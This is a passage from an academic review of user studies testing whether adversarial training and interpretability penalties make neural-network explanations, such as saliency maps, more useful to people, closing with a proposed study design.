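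### Whether a network's mistakes look reasonable

In Ross and Doshi-Velez's pilot study, 11 people judged adversarial examples. Each person saw 30 altered digits, ten made by attacking each of three networks: one trained normally, one with defensive distillation and one with a gradient penalty. Each attack changed an image until the network classified it as a chosen wrong digit. Participants didn't know the original digit. They entered the two digits they thought a reasonable classifier would most plausibly give, or said that no digit was plausible.

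| Training | MNIST, target judged most plausible | MNIST, mistake judged reasonable | SVHN, target judged most plausible | SVHN, mistake judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Defensive distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The penalised network's mistakes seemed reasonable more often than the ordinary network's, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 for MNIST and 0.08 for SVHN). A mistake also counted as reasonable when the participant found no digit plausible, so an attack could raise this score by making the image unreadable. In the columns for the most plausible digit, which avoid this problem, the penalised network had a clear lead on MNIST and a small one on SVHN.

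In written comments, participants called many of the penalised network's altered digits "actually fairly convincing" and thought that "spurious noise" had fooled the other two networks. These comments support the idea that a penalised network's gradient points towards changes that mean something to people, but they are only indirect evidence about saliency maps. The pilot also left out adversarial training, so it can't support Ross and Doshi-Velez's suggestion that adversarial training improves interpretability less than the gradient penalty does.

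### Ratings by students

Bhusal and colleagues showed saliency maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps were plain gradient maps from three networks: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and one that combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. Each student saw 60 maps, made from 20 images of clothes and CIFAR-10 objects, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end they saw the three maps for the same image side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

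| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training raised the ratings for both information and trust by about a point. Smoothing raised the information rating by a third of a point but the trust rating by only 0.06, which is too little to matter in practice. The students often described the ordinary network's maps as "too noisy" and those of the adversarially trained network as "sharper but incomplete". Even the best maps scored slightly above 3, the middle of the scale.

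The students trusted the less accurate networks more. They rated single classifications and couldn't see how often each network was wrong. Someone who chose a network by these ratings would choose one that makes about twice as many mistakes on both datasets.

Clearer maps could still be worth this price if they helped people to catch mistakes. Suppose a network is right with probability a, and its user spots and corrects a share c of its errors without rejecting any correct answers. The share of wrong final decisions is then (1 − a)(1 − c), and the robust network is the better choice only if

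$$(1-a_{\text{robust}})(1-c_{\text{robust}}) < (1-a_{\text{ordinary}})(1-c_{\text{ordinary}})$$

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's error rate was 19.5 per cent and the ordinary network's was 9.1 per cent. For the adversarially trained network to leave fewer errors uncaught, users would have to catch more than 53 per cent of its errors, even if they caught none of the ordinary network's. If they could catch 30 per cent of the ordinary network's errors, for instance by looking at the picture themselves, they would have to catch more than 67 per cent of the adversarially trained network's. We can't tell from ratings whether people come close to these figures.

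### Ratings by radiologists

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy so much. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) used a version with two sets of batch normalisation layers. These layers, found in many image networks, rescale a layer's outputs using their average and spread. One set was used for unaltered images and the other for attacked images, while both kinds of image shared all the other weights. AdvProp, which Nourelahi and colleagues included in their comparison, works in a similar way.

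Six radiologists independently rated gradient maps for 100 chest X-rays, 100 knee MRI scans and 100 lung CT scans. A score of 0 meant that the bright spots had nothing to do with the disease, and 5 meant that they pointed to it unambiguously.

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial, one set of normalisation layers | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
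| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The radiologists found the ordinary networks' maps almost useless. The maps from the networks with two sets of layers were much better, and the diagnostic accuracy of these networks did not differ significantly from that of the ordinary ones. With a single set of layers, adversarial training clearly lowered accuracy on the knee and lung images, where training data were scarce. Accuracy fell less for the chest network, which was trained on 191,027 X-rays.

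On 22,433 X-rays from another source, the network with two sets of layers was slightly worse than the ordinary one at recognising three conditions, including an enlarged heart. It was also less accurate and less consistent on pneumonia, which made up only 2.4 per cent of the training cases.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came just from training on more varied images. They trained networks on X-rays with random noise added, and one radiologist rated 100 maps from each. The scores were 1.14 for weak noise, 1.35 for strong noise and 2.14 for adversarial training. Random noise therefore doesn't seem to be enough to explain the improvement, although only one radiologist rated the maps.

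On the rating scale, 2 meant a "doubtful" moderate match with the disease and 3 meant a definite but partial match. Even the best maps averaged below 3. The scale also shares a weakness with localisation tests. It measures where the bright spots are, so a map that accurately showed a model relying on a shortcut would score badly.

The radiologists rated only gradient maps, so the study doesn't show whether Grad-CAM maps from the ordinary network would have been just as useful. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether their maps make diagnoses more accurate.

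### Changing a model's prediction

In Plumb and colleagues' user study, participants used explanations to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range, changing one feature at a time. The task reflects a common argument for explaining decisions, that someone unhappy with a prediction could use the explanation to find out what to change. ExpO, the penalty that makes a network easier to approximate with a linear model, had barely changed the prediction error on these data, so the study compared networks of nearly equal accuracy.

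Sixty participants recruited online each completed five rounds. In every round they saw an ordinary network and an ExpO network side by side, both starting from the same house. For each feature, the screen showed how much pressing a button should raise the price, according to the explanation. After every press, they saw the new price and a new explanation. Plumb and colleagues hid the feature names so that participants couldn't use what they knew about houses. They also arranged the buttons so that a press should always raise the price, but the price sometimes fell when the explanation was wrong.

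Plumb and colleagues removed six participants who had a round among the longest 1 per cent, assuming they had been clicking at random. The other 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one (p = 0.001). When asked which network's explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. When asked which network behaved more as they expected, 26 chose ExpO, 11 chose the ordinary network and 17 had no preference.

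Some of the people who preferred the ordinary network said it made the target easier to hit. Plumb and colleagues suspect that its predicted price sometimes jumped into the target range by luck, in which case these people preferred the network because its explanations were wrong.

The 30 per cent reduction in steps is the best evidence that a training penalty can help people perform a task. But the task removed most of the difficulty of the real situation. All changes were equally easy, whereas a real homeowner can't move the house to another district. Participants also didn't need to understand the network, only to press the button with the largest number and watch the price. A simple program that relied only on the explanations also did better with the ExpO network. Plumb and colleagues reasonably take this as confirmation that the explanations had improved, but it also shows that the task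 tests the explanations more than people's understanding. The number of steps may also depend on how steeply each network's price rises, which can differ for reasons other than the quality of the explanations.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a harder version of this task with hotel reviews. The models distinguished real reviews from fake ones with almost 90 per cent accuracy, while people manage about 60 per cent. Participants guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to make the model less confident without changing the opinion the review expressed. The task was harder because the highlighting that showed which words mattered during practice was removed for the test, so participants had to rely on what they had learned.

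One of the models was BERT, an early transformer language model. Highlighting from LIME or integrated gradients did not help people manipulate it in the test. People did manipulate it better when they had been given highlighting from a linear model, which Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT on all reviews, and a list of the words that mattered most in that linear model. These words have the same weight in every review, so a person can remember and reuse them. None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the model's answer.

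This result supports the aim of tree regularisation, which makes a network easier to imitate with one simple model over all its inputs. ExpO makes it easier to imitate only near each input. But Arora and colleagues imitated BERT without training it with any such penalty. A penalty could have made the imitation more accurate, but whether people would have benefited has yet to be tested.

### Teaching people with a robust network's gradients

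The largest effects on what people can do come from an experiment in which they never saw an explanation. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used the gradients of robust networks to alter photographs so that people would recognise the objects more easily. For an image x of class y, with K possible classes, they searched for the change that most raises the score of the correct class compared with the average of the others:

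$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; \left[ S_y(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne y} S_k(x+\delta) \right]$$

This is an adversarial attack in reverse, since it makes the network more certain of the right answer.

Talbot and colleagues first tested whether the altered images were easier for people to recognise, using only the correct class's score in the search. The 62 participants saw photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They recognised 75 per cent of the original images and up to 84 per cent of the altered ones. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the images more. Using an ordinary network's gradients to alter the images had a negligible effect.

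This is direct evidence that people can make sense of the gradients of robust networks but not those of ordinary networks. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 also worked better than with a budget of 1 or 10. This agrees with the computer measurements in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, where an intermediate level of robustness also gave the best results.

Talbot and colleagues then tried to teach people unfamiliar categories: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion and two kinds of colon tissue. Participants saw 128 training images and were told the right answer after each one, then took a test on 40 unaltered images without feedback. The full method started with strongly enhanced images that were easy to recognise, and reduced the enhancement as it introduced harder ones. The researchers judged difficulty by the robust network's score for the correct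 class, which predicted people's errors better than earlier measures did. They also tested the parts of the method separately, with about 30 people in most groups. In the tasks with four categories, guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy.

| Training images | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, chosen at random | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, fading over time | 58% | 45% |
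| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, easy ones first | 49% | 44% |
| Unaltered, same selection in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Full method | 60% | 47% |

People trained with the full method also took about a fifth less time to finish the same number of training images. On the colon images, their accuracy above chance was a third higher than that of people trained on unaltered images.

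However, selecting easier images without altering them worked almost as well as the full method, and the difference was not significant. A robust network may therefore help with teaching mostly by ranking images by difficulty. Talbot and colleagues also didn't repeat the learning experiment with an ordinary network's gradients.

The enhancement can't help with a new case, because it requires knowing the correct class. If a network enhanced an X-ray to match a wrong diagnosis, it would make that diagnosis look more convincing. Talbot and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes guided by robust networks moved people away from the right answer. They also noticed that strong enhancement made all harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. Most of the skin images show pale skin, so learners could form an idea of melanoma that doesn't fit darker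 skin.

### Letting people choose the model

Instead of guessing which property makes a model interpretable, researchers could measure how easily people use each candidate model and select the best. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, define interpretability by the time people need to work out a model's prediction. With T(x, M) for the average time on input x with model M, and T_max for a fixed limit, a model's score is proportional to

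$$\int \max\big(0,\; T_{\max} - T(x, M)\big)\, p(x)\, dx$$

where p(x) is the distribution of inputs. Every evaluation of this score requires a user study, so the method tries to use few of them:

1. Train several hundred models and keep those whose accuracy exceeds a threshold.
2. Ask people to predict the output of one of these models on a few inputs, and time them.
3. Use the times so far to estimate the times for similar models, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
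4. Test the model that looks most promising when both are taken into account, and repeat.

Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds on each of two datasets, with machine learning students and researchers as participants. Response times fell over the rounds. The search selected a decision tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and one that used few features for the census data. If this difference is real, no single penalty suits every problem, and the short paths favoured by tree regularisation may be right for only some datasets. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

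The evidence is limited because only seven people took part in the census experiment and nine in the mushroom experiment, and the differences between models were not statistically significant. The participants also saw only decision trees. For neural networks, Lage and colleagues proposed timing people on small trees that imitate the network near each input, but they tested this only in simulations, using computed scores instead of timing people. An earlier pilot with online workers had failed because response times varied too much between people. The workers averaged 31.6 and 30.9 seconds on two models with different path lengths, and running the whole search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000.

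Lage and colleagues ran simulations without participants that may be more useful to people who design penalties. They compared four computed measures: average path length, features per path, number of nodes and number of features used. The best model by one measure could rank very low by another. Estimating the right measure from a small sample of inputs often worked better than calculating the wrong one precisely. So a small user study might guide training better than a precise penalty that nobody has checked against people's needs.

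### Why ratings and localisation scores can mislead

Studies of explanations in general give further reasons for caution about ratings. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 people guessed someone's age from a photograph. Most participants also saw a network's prediction, and some of these saw one of three kinds of saliency map as well. The first kind came from the network itself, using integrated gradients. The second came from a different network that had learned to use background brightness as a shortcut. The third was random and marked places near the edge of the photograph. The predictions came from the same network in all three cases, so only the map differed.

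| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and the network's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and a map from the shortcut network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the network's prediction helped people guess ages, but adding a map made no significant difference, whatever its quality. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how closely people's guesses followed the prediction, and faulty maps did not significantly reduce it. One participant said the AI had done badly at recognising the face, but still went along with its predictions because the ages sounded mostly right. Presenting the network as a teammate called Pat, without any explanation, gave the same average error as showing the network's own maps. The trial was large enough to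 detect a difference of one year reliably, so smaller effects remain possible.

The random maps contained no information about the network, yet their average rating was above the middle of the scale. A fairly good rating alone is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the network. Bhusal and colleagues' students distinguished sharply between networks, but they saw all three kinds of map, which makes the differences easy to notice. Each of Chu and colleagues' participants saw only one kind, as a user of a real system normally would.

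These results also raise a problem for the mask penalties, because someone has to notice a shortcut before anyone can penalise it, and many people who saw maps highlighting the background still rated them as reasonable. But Chu and colleagues didn't ask them to look for faults, and a developer who is searching for shortcuts might do better.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell a network's correct answers from its mistakes. For each image, the 320 participants saw the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. A third of the images were correctly classified, a third were ordinary mistakes and a third were adversarial examples. There were two sets of images, one covering all kinds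 of object and the other breeds of dog.

| Shown in addition to the confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map of the most influential region | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without using the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did no better than a map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. On dog images, two of the aids made people perform significantly worse.

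Heat maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and weighted the other images by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people with heat maps were right up to 88.8 per cent. But the map made without the network also helped, so the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object. On images of dogs, people did worse than the automatic rule, with or without heat maps.

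Nguyen and colleagues planned to include plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, but dropped them because people in a pilot found the maps too noisy to use. Those maps came from an ordinary ResNet-34. Adversarial training makes such maps clearer, so the trial doesn't show whether a robust network's gradient maps would have helped.

The trial weakens one argument for robust networks. Nourelahi and colleagues had found that these networks' gradient maps do better on two localisation tests, the pointing game and the overlap between boxes. But Nguyen and colleagues compared three localisation scores, including these two, with people's performance and found that the scores predicted it poorly, so a better score is apparently a weak sign that a map will help people.

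### What a decisive study would compare

The studies of constrained networks each have a limitation. Bhusal and colleagues tested a robust network but measured only people's opinions. Han and colleagues recruited experts and compared networks of nearly equal accuracy, but did not ask the experts to make diagnoses. Plumb and colleagues measured how well people performed a task, but the task did not require them to judge whether a prediction was right.

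A decisive study would have people make the same decisions with an ordinary network and a constrained one of equal accuracy, and count how many decisions were correct. Researchers could match accuracy by using two sets of normalisation layers, as in Han and colleagues' networks, or by deliberately weakening the ordinary network, as Zhang and Zhu did when they tested for shape and texture. Matching accuracy would isolate the effect of clearer explanations, but someone choosing a network for real use would also need results for the ordinary network at its full accuracy.

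Comparing the two networks with their maps isn't enough, because the predictions may differ in other ways. Robust networks tend to report lower confidence, for example, which could make people more careful even without a map. The study therefore needs four groups: each network with its map and each without. If D is the share of correct decisions in a group, the effect of the constraint on the usefulness of explanations is

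$$(D_{\text{constrained, map}} - D_{\text{constrained, no map}}) - (D_{\text{ordinary, map}} - D_{\text{ordinary, no map}})$$

Adding two groups would make the result easier to interpret. One would see Grad-CAM maps from the ordinary network, since these need no special training. The other would see maps made without any network, which would help show whether people benefit from information about the network or only from having the object pointed out.

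The cases should include many of the network's mistakes, some of them caused by shortcuts, and researchers should report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Otherwise, a map that makes people accept every prediction could look helpful because the network is usually right. The same design would suit concept bottlenecks. Radiologists would correct the concepts, and researchers would record the final grades and how long the radiologists took.

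Such a study would have to be large. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet trial, individual scores typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points, and each group had about 32 people. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least 5 or 6 points. With the same variation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point effect in the four-group comparison would require about 220 people per group, or nearly 900 in total. Chu and colleagues recruited more people than that online. Radiologists are much harder to recruit, so each would have to work under all four conditions, with different images in each.
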